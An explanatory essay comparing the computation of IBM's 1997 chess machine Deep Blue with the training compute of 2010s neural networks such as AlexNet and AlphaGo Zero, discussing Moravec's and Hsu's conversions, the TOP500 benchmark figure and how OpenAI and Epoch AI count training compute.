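# Comparing the computation of 1990s chess computers with that of 2010s deep-learning training runs

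## How Deep Blue computed, and how a neural network is trained

Deep Blue was a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match in New York. No computer had won such a match under tournament time controls before. Its strength came mostly from search. On each turn it examined possible continuations of the game, at about 200 million board positions a second, and played the move that led to the best outcome it had found.

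Unlike Deep Blue, the best-known AI systems of the 2010s got their strength from training. Three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with AlexNet, which sorts photographs into categories. AlphaGo Zero, which the London company DeepMind published in 2017, plays the board game Go. Both use neural networks, which are large formulas full of adjustable numbers. To train each system, a computer spent days adjusting these numbers until the outputs were right. The amount of arithmetic this takes, called training compute, later became a common measure of progress in AI, but the charts that plot it don't include Deep Blue.

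Whether Deep Blue's computation can be compared numerically with that of AlexNet or AlphaGo Zero depends on what counts as an operation, meaning one elementary step of a computer, such as an addition, a multiplication or an instruction. Deep Blue and the neural networks used their operations for such different work that it helps to go through each before counting anything.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

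A chess program builds a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each new position has branches for the opponent's replies. Each level of the tree is one move by one side, called a ply. The tree grows far too fast for a program to reach the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth, scores every position there, and passes the scores back towards the root. At each position along the way, it takes the highest score among the branches on the program's turn and the lowest on the opponent's. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chess chip, traces this minimax scheme to a 1949 outline by Claude Shannon.

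The program can skip much of the tree without changing its choice of move. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) illustrates this with a tree that has four end positions. In chess terms, White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. After A, the replies lead to scores of 3 and 6, where higher is better for White. Black would choose the 3, so A is worth 3. The program then finds that Black's first reply to B leads to a score of 2. It can stop there, because Black can hold White to 2 or less after B, whatever the last position is worth, and White can get 3 from A. The program chooses the same move and computes the same value as a full search would, without scoring the fourth position. This method is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two bounds, alpha and beta, that the program updates as it searches.

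Skipping one position in four is a small saving, but the saving grows quickly with depth. If every position offers *w* moves and the program looks *d* plies ahead, plain minimax scores *w*^*d* end positions. With the best move ordering, alpha-beta scores only *w*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *w*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For ten moves and six plies, that is 1,999 positions instead of a million, so the program can search about twice as deep with the same effort. The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. Had it looked at B before A, it would have scored all four positions, and with the worst possible ordering alpha-beta saves nothing.

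Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions for each move, and Hsu estimates that the alpha-beta algorithm made a search of this size up to 40 billion times faster. The number of positions searched therefore depends on the algorithm, and a machine without alpha-beta could have done vastly more computation and played the same move.

The scores come from an evaluation function, which is essentially a weighted sum. The program checks a position for features such as material, mobility or the safety of the king, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. Deep Blue's function had about 8,000 features. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes one small part of it in full, the value of rooks on each file (column) of the board. For each side, the chip held a table of 192 entries. The entry used depended on whether an enemy pawn stood on the file, which of four kinds of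 obstacle blocked it, whether a friendly pawn stood there, how many rooks the side had on it (none, one or two), and how close the file was to the centre, which gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations. Each entry had ten bits, six for the value of the formation and four for how much it counted towards an attack on the king. The rest of the function worked in much the same way, by looking up values and adding small whole numbers. The final score was a 16-bit integer, with a second integer to break ties.

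Deep Blue used almost no machine learning, and people chose most of these values by hand. In one small exception, the team used an automatic method to analyse the weights for the pawns that shelter a king, found the hand-set values systematically too low, and raised them before the 1997 match.

A static score can mislead badly in the middle of an exchange, when one side has just taken a queen and the other is about to recapture. Deep Blue therefore searched captures and certain checks beyond the normal depth until the position had settled. Chess programmers call this quiescence search, and according to Hsu a program usually spends at least half its time on it.

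### Thirty processors and 480 chips

Deep Blue ran on an IBM RS/6000 SP, a supercomputer with 30 general-purpose processors, each with 16 special-purpose chess chips attached. The search ran in three layers. In Hsu's example of a 12-ply search, one processor acts as master and searches the first four plies in software, which increases the number of positions about a thousandfold. All 30 processors then search the next four plies, and the number grows by another factor of a thousand. The chips search the last four plies and do the quiescence search.

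The software searched under one per cent of the positions but covered about two thirds of the depth. It also selected which lines to search further, and could extend forcing lines, where one side has few sensible replies, to about 40 plies. The chips were fast, but no new features could be added to their evaluation once they were made. The engineers could still change the weights, and did so between games of the match.

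Each chip contained about 1.5 million transistors and did three main jobs. The move generator was an 8 × 8 array of circuits, one for each square of the board. To find a capture, the circuits for squares holding the moving side's pieces sent attack signals across the array, and an arbitration circuit picked the most valuable enemy piece under attack. Signals then ran backwards from that square to find the least valuable piece that could take it. Pawn takes queen therefore came before queen takes pawn, which is roughly the order that alpha-beta needs. The array worked out all the moves at once to deliver one. Hsu points out that this would be absurdly wasteful in software, but in hardware it took no extra time.

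The evaluation circuits had a fast part, which took one clock cycle and scored the heavily weighted features, chiefly which pieces were on the board and where. A slow part scanned the board file by file in 11 cycles, but at realistic depths only about 15 per cent of positions required it. The search control ran a simplified alpha-beta search that determined only whether a position was better or worse than a given test value. A chip took about ten cycles of 40 to 50 nanoseconds per position, which matches the team's rating of 2 to 2.5 million positions a second.

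The number of operations per chess position depends on what is counted. The chip took ten clock cycles per position, and Hsu estimates that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions for the same work. The chip performed almost no floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers with a movable decimal point, because it worked with small integers. A widely available figure, from IBM's company history page *Deep Blue*, puts the machine's speed at 11.38 billion FLOP a second. (The page also lists 32 processors, where the engineers count 30.) Since this figure counts floating-point operations, it can hardly include the chess chips. It more likely describes only the general-purpose processors, which handled less than one position in a hundred.

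### What happens in a training run

A neural network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. For an image classifier such as AlexNet, the inputs are the brightness values of a photograph's pixels, and the outputs are probabilities, one for each category. The network computes the outputs from the inputs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own adjustable numbers, called parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. Running one input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

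The parameters start out random, so the outputs are more or less random too. The training program runs a batch of examples forward through the network and compares the outputs with the right answers to calculate a single measure of error, the loss. In the backward pass, the program works back from the loss through the layers and calculates, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many times on fresh batches.

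A network with one parameter is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it multiplies its input by *w*, which starts at 1, and that the right answer for an input of 2 is 6. The forward pass gives 2, so the error is 4 and the loss (the error squared) is 16. The backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to *w*, which is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so *w* should rise to reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.05 it rises by 0.8, to 1.8. The next forward pass gives 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. After enough rounds *w* settles at 3. A real training run adjusts millions of parameters at once in this way.

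Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition of floating-point numbers, so researchers count it in FLOP. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. For an ordinary network, the computation in a pass depends on the size of the network and not on what the photograph shows, so the total can be calculated from the design and the number of examples. The total for Deep Blue's search can't be calculated this way, because it depended on how well the moves happened to be ordered and how many forcing lines the position contained.

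### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlexNet was trained on labeled photographs. AlphaGo Zero produced its own training examples by playing against itself. It started from random play and the rules of Go, whereas earlier versions of AlphaGo had first trained on thousands of human games (Silver and Hassabis 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

The method described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* combines a network with a search. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move, **p**, and an estimate of who will win, *v*. The search runs many short simulations, each of which starts at the current position and moves down the tree, favouring moves that have done well so far and moves that the network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the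 network evaluates it once, and the result is added to the average for every move along the path. After 1,600 simulations, or about 0.4 seconds, AlphaGo Zero chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. It averages its scores, whereas Deep Blue took maxima and minima.

The search usually finds better moves than the network proposes unaided, and the whole scheme turns on this gap. For each position in a game of self-play the program stores the search's move probabilities, **π**, and the eventual winner, *z*. Training then adjusts the network so that **p** comes closer to **π** and *v* closer to *z*, by gradient descent on the loss

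*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third discourages large parameters (θ stands for all of them), which helps keep the network from merely memorising its examples. The updated network then guides the search in the next batch of games, which supply better examples for the next round of updates. In the shorter of the two published runs, this cycle ran for about three days, covering 4.9 million games and 700,000 updates, each on 2,048 positions.

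AlphaZero applies nearly the same procedure to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. The trained program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish. Each position AlphaZero examined required a full pass through a large network, so a low count of positions can still involve a lot of computation. Positions per second works for ranking chess machines of similar design, but not as a general unit of computation.

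### Rate and total, playing and training, peak and achieved

Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second is a rate, while training compute is a total, so the two can't be compared directly. The terms are easy to confuse because IBM uses "flops" for operations per second, while in machine learning it often means a number of operations. Here FLOP/s is the rate and FLOP the total. The petaflop/s-day, another common unit, is also a total. It equals 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Converting Deep Blue's rate into a total requires choosing a length of time, which could be one move of about three minutes, one game, or the whole match. A training run has a definite length, usually days, so a slower machine can perform more operations in a training run than a faster one does in a single move or game.

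Nearly all of the computation Deep Blue is famous for was playing compute, used to choose moves in actual games. AlphaZero's playing compute was done by the single machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural-network arithmetic) that played Stockfish. Training AlphaZero took 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 64 TPUs of a later generation to update the network. Comparing Deep Blue's match with AlphaZero's training run therefore means comparing playing compute with training compute.

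Training and play overlap, because most of AlphaGo Zero's training consisted of playing games against itself. If a game of Go lasts around 200 moves, its 4.9 million games contained about a billion positions. Each position took up to 1,600 forward passes to produce, and the updates then used it once or twice. Deep Blue also relied on computation done before its match against Kasparov, though this was not training in the neural-network sense. The machine checked each of the roughly 4,000 positions in its opening book in overnight runs. It also had databases, computed earlier by other people, that gave the outcome of every endgame with five or fewer pieces.

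Deep Blue searched well below its peak speed. Its 480 chips could each search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, or about a billion in total, a speed that Hsu labels "guaranteed not to exceed". He gives a sustained speed of 200 million. Campbell and colleagues report about 100 million for sharp tactical positions, close to 200 million for quiet ones, and an average of 126 million over all searches in the match that lasted more than a minute. That average is about an eighth of the peak, partly because the master processor could not hand out work fast enough. Processors in a training run also fall short of their rated speed, and the fraction they achieve is called utilisation. A fair comparison should therefore use either achieved speed for both systems or peak speed for both.

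Even with all that settled, people can still take three positions on the opening question. The first is that a common scale exists, and Deep Blue can be compared with any other machine by working out how fast an ordinary computer would have to be to do the chess chips' job. The second is that the charts measure the training of systems that learn, so Deep Blue does not belong on them, because its engineers set nearly all of its values by hand. The third and most sceptical position is that operation counts cannot be compared across machines at all. A table look-up on a chess chip and a multiplication on a TPU are different things, and the conversion rate between them depends on the task, the algorithm and how well the work divides among many processors. Someone can accept a common scale for playing and still keep Deep Blue off a chart of training runs, so the first two positions are compatible,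 but the third, if it is right, undermines both.

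## The case for one scale: rating a chess machine by the computer that could imitate it

The best-known way to compare Deep Blue with other computers on one scale comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In a chart of the computing power of machines and animals, *MIPS and megabytes* (Moravec, 1998) rates each entry by the speed and memory of the smallest universal computer that could mimic its behaviour. A universal computer is an ordinary programmable one, which can do any calculation given the right program. The rating of a special-purpose machine is therefore its general-purpose equivalent, the speed an ordinary computer would need to do the same job, regardless of how the machine works internally.

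Moravec gives speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions a second, the usual unit of computer speed in the 1990s. He rates Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, or 3 trillion instructions a second, for chess, because an ordinary computer of that speed could take over its search. For any other task he rates it at about a thousand MIPS, because only its general-purpose processors can help. Moravec adds that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of one built for a single task.

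In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) rates Deep Blue at 3.2 trillion instructions a second. He multiplies the 200 million positions it examined each second by 16,000, his figure for the average number of instructions that chess programs on ordinary computers use per position. He says the machine had 256 chess chips when it had 480, but the error doesn't affect the result because the calculation doesn't use the number of chips.

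### Deep Blue as a check on the brain

Moravec's larger aim was to estimate when computers would match people, which required a rating for the human brain. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in each image and processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec puts it at 100 million MIPS.

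Moravec's extrapolation from retina to brain assumes that nerve tissue does about the same amount of computing per cubic centimetre throughout the brain. He wanted independent support and found it in Deep Blue, which played roughly as well as Kasparov with 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thinks Kasparov, though hardly anyone else, could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concludes that the match supports his estimate.

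This is weak support for Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Nobody has measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess, and an efficiency of 1/10 or 1/300 would have sounded about as plausible. The check could have counted against the estimate only if the estimate had been lower than Deep Blue's rating, and even then Moravec could have answered that Deep Blue's method was wasteful. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov did not, so we can infer little about the computation in his head from the computation Deep Blue needed to equal him. But Deep Blue's rating of 3 million MIPS doesn't depend on the brain estimate.

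### The designers' own conversions

In his 1999 article, Hsu, the chip's designer, makes his own conversion. He multiplies his figure of up to 40,000 instructions per position by the chip's top speed, and so equates one chip to a computer doing 100 billion instructions a second. For the whole system, he gives 40 trillion operations a second at peak speed and 8 trillion at sustained speed.

Those two totals treat 40,000 as the average for a position, although Hsu introduced it as the upper limit. He had been more cautious in an August 1998 talk at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. His slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, rate a chip at 25 to 100 billion instructions per second. At 2.5 million positions per second, that is 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position. David Fotland, who was in the audience, wrote in his online report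 *Deep Blue chip talk* (1998) that Hsu estimated about 10,000.

Hsu doesn't explain the range, but the design of the chip suggests a reason. Only about 15 per cent of positions needed the slow part of the evaluation, which is by far the most complicated. If a program needed 40,000 instructions for each of those positions and about 4,700 for each of the others, the average would be 10,000. The upper figure would then be for the hardest positions, and the lower one the average for a typical mixture.

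While the machine was still under construction, its designers rated one chip at 10,000 MIPS, or 10 billion instructions a second, which is a tenth of the later rating (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995, *Deep Blue System Overview*). They expected the chip to search 3 to 5 million positions a second, faster than it turned out to be, but they assumed that a program would need only 2,000 to 3,000 instructions for each position.

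The machine's rating depends on the figures used for instructions per position and for its speed. The table shows the ratings in trillions of instructions a second. The speed of 126 million positions a second is Campbell and colleagues' average for the longer searches of the 1997 match, and the speed of 1.2 billion is 480 chips multiplied by 2.5 million positions a second each.

| Instructions per position | Source of the figure | At 126 million positions/s | At 200 million positions/s | At 1.2 billion positions/s |
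|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000–3,000 | Hsu and colleagues, before the machine was complete | 0.25–0.38 | 0.4–0.6 | 2.4–3.6 |
| 10,000 | Fotland, reporting Hsu's talk | 1.3 | 2 | 12 |
| 16,000 | Moravec, for ordinary chess programs | 2.0 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 40,000 | Hsu, in the 1999 article | 5.0 | 8 | 48 |

Two people who both cite Hsu can therefore give figures as different as 2 trillion and 48 trillion instructions a second, a factor of 24. A factor of four comes from the instructions counted per position, and a factor of six from using the chips' rated speed instead of the speed the system sustained. Hsu's own peak of 40 trillion is lower than 48 trillion because he rounds the combined speed of the chips down to a billion positions a second. The comparison with the brain also varies. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue comes to between 1/250 and about 1/12 of Moravec's estimate for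 the brain.

Under Moravec's rule the right speed is the one Deep Blue achieved, which settles the factor of six and leaves the first two speeds in the table. A chip that is waiting for work examines no positions, so an imitating computer has nothing to reproduce while it waits. The 48 trillion figure assumes that all 480 chips were busy all the time, which was never the case in Deep Blue. In 1995 the designers planned a machine of 1,024 chips and assumed it would achieve 30 per cent of its raw speed, whereas the 480 chips of the final system achieved about a fifth. Hsu thought that more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team chose to spend the time on chess knowledge.

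### What the 11.38 billion figure measures

Readers are most likely to see a different speed, the 11.38 billion FLOP/s (11.38 GFLOPS) on IBM's history page. The page gives it in the same sentence as the 200 million positions a second, which suggests that both numbers describe the machine as it played chess.

The 11.38 billion FLOP/s figure is a measured benchmark score from the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The entry, *SP P2SC 120 MHz*, names Deep Blue as the site and lists 32 POWER2 processors at 120 MHz, with a theoretical peak of 15.36 billion FLOP/s. The machine ranked 259th in June 1997, a month after the match. The entry counts the general-purpose processors and doesn't mention the chess chips. IBM's page probably also takes its count of 32 from this entry.

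In the benchmark, called LINPACK, a computer solves a large set of linear equations in which almost every unknown appears in almost every equation. It subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to remove one unknown at a time, until it can read off the answers. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* gives the count for *n* equations as about ⅔*n*³ floating-point operations. The largest problem in Deep Blue's entry had 19,500 equations, which take about 4.9 trillion operations. At 11.38 billion operations a second, the run would have taken a little over seven minutes.

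The chess chips could not have contributed to Deep Blue's LINPACK score, because they worked with small integers and LINPACK requires 64-bit floating-point numbers. The rules exclude programs that work at lower precision or build floating-point arithmetic out of integer operations. TOP500 also lists an ordinary IBM SP with 256 of the same processors and no chess hardware, which scored 83.37 billion FLOP/s, or 0.33 billion per processor. Deep Blue's score was 0.36 billion per processor, about what one would expect from the processors alone.

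Dividing IBM's two numbers gives 57 operations for each chess position, against Hsu's 10,000 to 40,000 instructions. By Hsu's conversions, 11.38 billion is therefore about 180 to 700 times too low as a measure of Deep Blue's speed at chess. It is a fair figure for the host computer's speed at numerical work, and it suggests that Moravec's thousand MIPS is too low for that purpose. A POWER2 instruction can do at most one multiplication and one addition together, so 11.38 billion FLOP/s requires at least 5.7 billion instructions a second, or 5,700 MIPS.

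### How good is the imitating program?

The best argument for Moravec's rule is that it rates a machine by the work it gets done. Counting circuit operations instead gives strange results for a chess chip. To detect repeated positions, for instance, Deep Blue's chip compared the current position with each of the last 32. A program would normally look the position up in a table, which takes about the same time however many positions are stored. Hsu preferred the longer method because a comparison in hardware takes only as long as a signal needs to pass through a gate. Counting these comparisons would overstate Deep Blue's computation, because no program has to make them. Counting clock cycles would understate it, because the chip needed only about ten for a position that takes a program thousands of instructions. Moravec's rule avoids both problems, and it includes the work of the chess chips,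 which LINPACK leaves out.

However, the result depends on the program as well as the machine. If a programmer finds a way to reproduce the chip's work in half as many instructions, Deep Blue's rating halves, even though the machine is the same. The effect can be large. The designers' own estimate rose from 2,000–3,000 instructions a position in 1995 to as many as 40,000 in 1999. Part of the rise may reflect changes to the chip, which Hsu revised heavily for the 1997 match, adding the circuit that detects repetitions, among other things. But the number of transistors grew only from about 1 million to 1.5 million, so it seems likely that much of the difference comes from the program the designers had in mind. In 1995 they described their figure as an assumption about "coding efficiency".

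Hsu's test games support the same conclusion. In early 1997 a hardware bug and a reduced clock speed held a single chip to between 7 and 14 per cent of its normal speed, or between 140,000 and 350,000 positions a second. Hsu says that this was about as fast as the fastest-searching commercial program on a PC with a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. The PC therefore used roughly 500 to 1,300 clock cycles on each position. A Pentium Pro completes at most three instructions a cycle, so the program used fewer than 4,000 instructions a position, well below Moravec's average of 16,000. At 4,000 instructions a position, Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second would be equivalent to 0.8 trillion instructions a second.

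The slowed chip nevertheless won all ten of its games against two such programs. Hsu attributes this to weaknesses in the programs' chess knowledge, which the chip exploited repeatedly. A program that uses under 4,000 instructions to examine a position probably examines it less thoroughly than the chip did. Moravec's multiplication treats all positions alike, so it rates Deep Blue as an ordinary chess program running very fast. Hsu's conversion is better in this respect because it is based on the work his chip did.

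The evidence doesn't show that the number of instructions per position has fallen steadily as programmers improved. A comment under *measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives speeds for a much later program, Stockfish 9. On a modern AMD processor rated at 304,510 MIPS, it examines 14.4 million positions a second, or about 21,000 instructions per position. On an old 150 MHz Pentium rated at 282 MIPS, it examines 5,626 positions a second, or about 50,000 instructions per position. Programs seldom run at a processor's rated speed, so the true numbers are probably lower. Still, these figures don't show a large drop in instructions per position, and they differ more than twofold for the same program on different computers. Later programs did match Deep Blue's strength with far less computation, but much of that reduction came from examining fewer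 positions.

A defender of the rule can answer that Moravec rates a machine by the *smallest* computer that could imitate it. If a better program can imitate the machine on a slower computer than earlier programs needed, the estimate falls, but the quantity being estimated stays the same. Moravec treated the brain the same way. His estimate of 100 million MIPS is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and he concedes that it would probably not be enough to simulate the neurons one by one.

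The answer is consistent, but it makes the rating very hard to know. Nobody has shown that 2,000 instructions per position, or any other number, is the minimum needed, so every figure in the table is at best an upper limit, and the true rating could be far below all of them.

The rating also depends on what the smallest computer has to imitate. Moravec's rule refers to behaviour, but his calculation assumes a computer that examines as many positions as Deep Blue did. If playing equally good chess is enough, then any program of the same strength qualifies, however few positions it examines, and the rating becomes a measure of how hard it is to play chess at that level. Taken literally, the rule requires even less, because Deep Blue's published behaviour in 1997 consists of six games, which a pocket calculator with a list of the moves could reproduce. Moravec would presumably require the right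 move in any position, and because he rates memory as well as speed, a gigantic table of answers would not count as a small machine. But programs can often save time by storing results instead of recomputing them. The slowest computer that qualifies and the one with the least memory may therefore be different machines, and the rule doesn't specify which of them is the smallest.

Rating Deep Blue at a theoretical minimum would also understate its computation relative to that of neural networks, by an unknown amount. The training compute of AlexNet or AlphaGo Zero is counted as the arithmetic its training run actually performed, not the least arithmetic that could have produced an equally good network.

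A more useful rating specifies the imitating computer's task instead of seeking the minimum computation. Suppose that the computer has to search the same positions as Deep Blue and give them the same scores, using a competent program of the late 1990s. Hsu's figure of 10,000 to 40,000 instructions a position then fits best, because it describes his own chip's work, though the designers' lower figure from 1995 is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. At Deep Blue's sustained speed of 200 million positions a second, Hsu's figure gives 2 to 8 trillion instructions a second, a range that includes Moravec's 3 trillion. At the average speed of the longer searches in the match, the range is 1.3 to 5 trillion. These figures are in instructions, not FLOP, but like a figure for training compute they refer to work that a machine actually did.

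## The case for counting only the training of systems that learn

The charts that forecasters use show training runs, so Deep Blue has no place on them, even with a careful rating in instructions per second. The best-known chart, in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), shows the computation used to train prominent neural networks, which increased 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

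OpenAI attributes progress in AI to better algorithms, more data and more computation, and notes that only computation is easy to measure. It argues for measuring the computation used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single processor or the capacity of the largest data centre, because that number is the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. A company that trained a separate small network on each of 10,000 processors would use a great deal of computation in total, but none of the networks would be better than one processor could make it.

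The argument leaves out the computation used to run finished models, which OpenAI notes was most of the computation done with neural networks in 2018. For a network like AlexNet the omission matters little, since classifying a million photographs takes a million times as much work as classifying one and doesn't make the classifier any better. Deep Blue, however, tended to choose better moves the more positions it searched, and its engineers had set nearly all its values by hand. Its training compute would therefore be a poor measure of its strength, so by OpenAI's own reasoning it is the wrong number to plot for Deep Blue.

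In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI extended the chart back to 1959. A footnote explains that the analysis covers only the training of models. It therefore leaves out expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, even though they attracted a lot of investment at the time. The post doesn't mention Deep Blue, which wasn't an expert system in the usual sense because so much of its strength came from search. But the same reason for leaving out expert systems applies to Deep Blue, since it had no large training run to measure. In his textbook, Plaat similarly groups Deep Blue with programs that rely on knowledge of one particular game, and AlphaGo Zero with programs that teach themselves.

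The evidence that training compute tracks power is weaker than the chart might suggest. OpenAI claims only that more computation "seems to lead predictably to better performance" within many domains, and it lists important results that needed little computation. The original transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, and its design is behind today's large language models. A translation system from the year before took an estimated 79 petaflop/s-days.

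### AlexNet, counted twice

OpenAI counts each addition and each multiplication as one operation. It ignores precision, so multiplying two short numbers counts as much as multiplying two long ones, a convention that not everyone accepts. It estimates how many operations the processors performed, rather than how many they could have performed at peak speed. It also ignores ensembles, in which developers train several networks and combine their answers.

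There are two ways to arrive at a total, and AlexNet is one of the systems for which OpenAI gives both. The first works from the design of the network. One forward pass through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, each of which is two operations. The backward pass brings the cost to three times that. The training program went through 1.2 million photographs 90 times:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations.

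OpenAI gives the result as 470 petaFLOP, or 4.7 × 10^17 operations. The small difference is presumably due to rounding in the printed inputs.

The second method works from the hardware. AlexNet's developers reported that training took five to six days on two graphics processors, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. OpenAI assumes that the program used 33 per cent of that speed:

2 × 1.58 trillion × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 operations.

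The result is 500 petaFLOP, within about 6 per cent of the first. Assuming peak speed instead would triple it to 1,500 petaFLOP. The 33 per cent utilisation used here is OpenAI's usual figure for graphics processors, based on its own experience. For ordinary processors, OpenAI assumes 17 per cent.

OpenAI publishes both calculations for four other systems, and the two results differ by at most a factor of 1.5. This is good evidence that its totals for the 2010s are accurate to within a factor of two or three, as it claims. Some estimates are much less certain. The published hardware details for the translation system mentioned above describe a research model. The production model used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so OpenAI multiplied its result by the square root of 1,000, or about 32. For systems from before 2012, OpenAI aims only for the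 right order of magnitude.

### Where the line runs in later datasets

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original chart and ten more in the addendum. It includes only machine learning systems, and its trend for 1952 to 2010 is based on just 19 of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built on this data to create a much larger dataset, which it still maintains.

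Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a documentation page for the dataset, limits entries to models that have a learning component and have actually been trained. This excludes algorithms that don't learn and purely theoretical designs. In June 2026 the dataset contained 3,545 models, 215 of them from before 2010. Epoch AI calls its coverage of that earlier period "quite sparse".

Deep Blue appears in a table of models that Epoch AI published with an analysis of how many processors developers use for training, although these rules would seem to exclude it. The entry lists IBM as the organisation and May 1997 as the date, but the training compute is "NA", so it can't be plotted. The table also has "NA" for many systems that certainly learned, so the term doesn't mean zero. Epoch AI doesn't explain why Deep Blue qualifies. It may be because some of its weights were tuned automatically, or simply because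 it is famous.

Deep Blue is absent from the charts because its operations went into choosing moves, not setting parameters. Its chips worked with small integers, but that alone would not exclude it. OpenAI counts additions and multiplications of every kind, and admits that this makes "FLOP" a slight misnomer. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the page on how it calculates its figures, accepts integer operations for older models.

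Two other chess programs in the table, AlphaZero and NeuroChess, do have training compute figures. NeuroChess, a 1994 program that learned to evaluate positions from the results of games, used 8.6 × 10^11 FLOP in training. It was much weaker than the conventional chess programs of its day, so the dataset has a value for a weak program but none for the strongest chess machine of the 1990s. This is reasonable in a record of machine learning but would be misleading in a record of computer chess.

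### TD-Gammon, a 1990s program that learned

Backgammon offers a better comparison from the same decade, because its best-known learning program was also a very strong player. Gerald Tesauro developed TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. Its neural network estimated each side's chances of winning from a given position. The program played against itself, and after each move it adjusted the network's parameters to bring the estimate for the previous position closer to the estimate for the new one. At the end of the game, it used the actual result instead of a new estimate. Later estimates in a game are usually better because less of the game remains, so information about the outcome gradually spreads back to earlier positions. "TD" stands for temporal difference, the difference between successive estimates.

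TD-Gammon meets all the conditions for a chart of training compute, and OpenAI's extended chart includes version 2.1. Epoch AI puts TD-Gammon's training at 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP and AlexNet's at 4.7 × 10^17, about 26,000 times as much. If the TD-Gammon figure is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the true ratio is between 2,600 and 260,000. That range is wide, but both figures count the arithmetic that set a network's parameters, so comparing them requires no conversion between kinds of machine.

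The same figure also shows how much the rule leaves out. If Deep Blue ran 2 to 8 trillion instructions a second, as rated, it did as many operations in two to nine seconds of play as TD-Gammon did in its whole training. An instruction and a FLOP are different units, but Deep Blue played for hours, so no plausible conversion would close the gap. IBM built both systems within a few years of each other. OpenAI never presents its chart as a record of the largest AI computations of the 1990s, and a reader who took it as one would be badly misled.

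### What Deep Blue learned from data

One objection to leaving Deep Blue out is that some of its values came from data, so its training compute was small but not zero. The clearest case is the automatic analysis of the pawn-shelter weights before the 1997 match. Campbell and colleagues identify the method as comparison training, which Tesauro, the developer of TD-Gammon, had described in 1988. In comparison training, a program compares the position after an expert's move with the positions that other moves would have led to, and adjusts its weights so that the expert's choice scores higher. Campbell and colleagues don't give the number of games or the computing time.

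The two tables for pawn shelter have 384 entries each, or 768 of the 8,150 adjustable parameters listed for the evaluation function. If the analysis was confined to those tables, it covered about 9 per cent of them. On the 1996 version of the machine, the team used a second tool that varied the weights of selected features step by step in search of better values. Features whose weights never settled became candidates for redesign. In both cases the software helped people decide what to change, whereas in a neural network the training program sets the parameters itself.

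Deep Blue also used 700,000 grandmaster games. When its prepared openings ran out, a mechanism called the extended book gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that grandmasters had played often, recently and with success. The team wrote the formula by hand, but its inputs came from the games, so one could reasonably call this learning from data. Processing the games can't have taken much computation. If a program went through 80 positions in each game and used 10,000 instructions on each position, it would need 5.6 × 10^11 instructions, less than the figure for NeuroChess.

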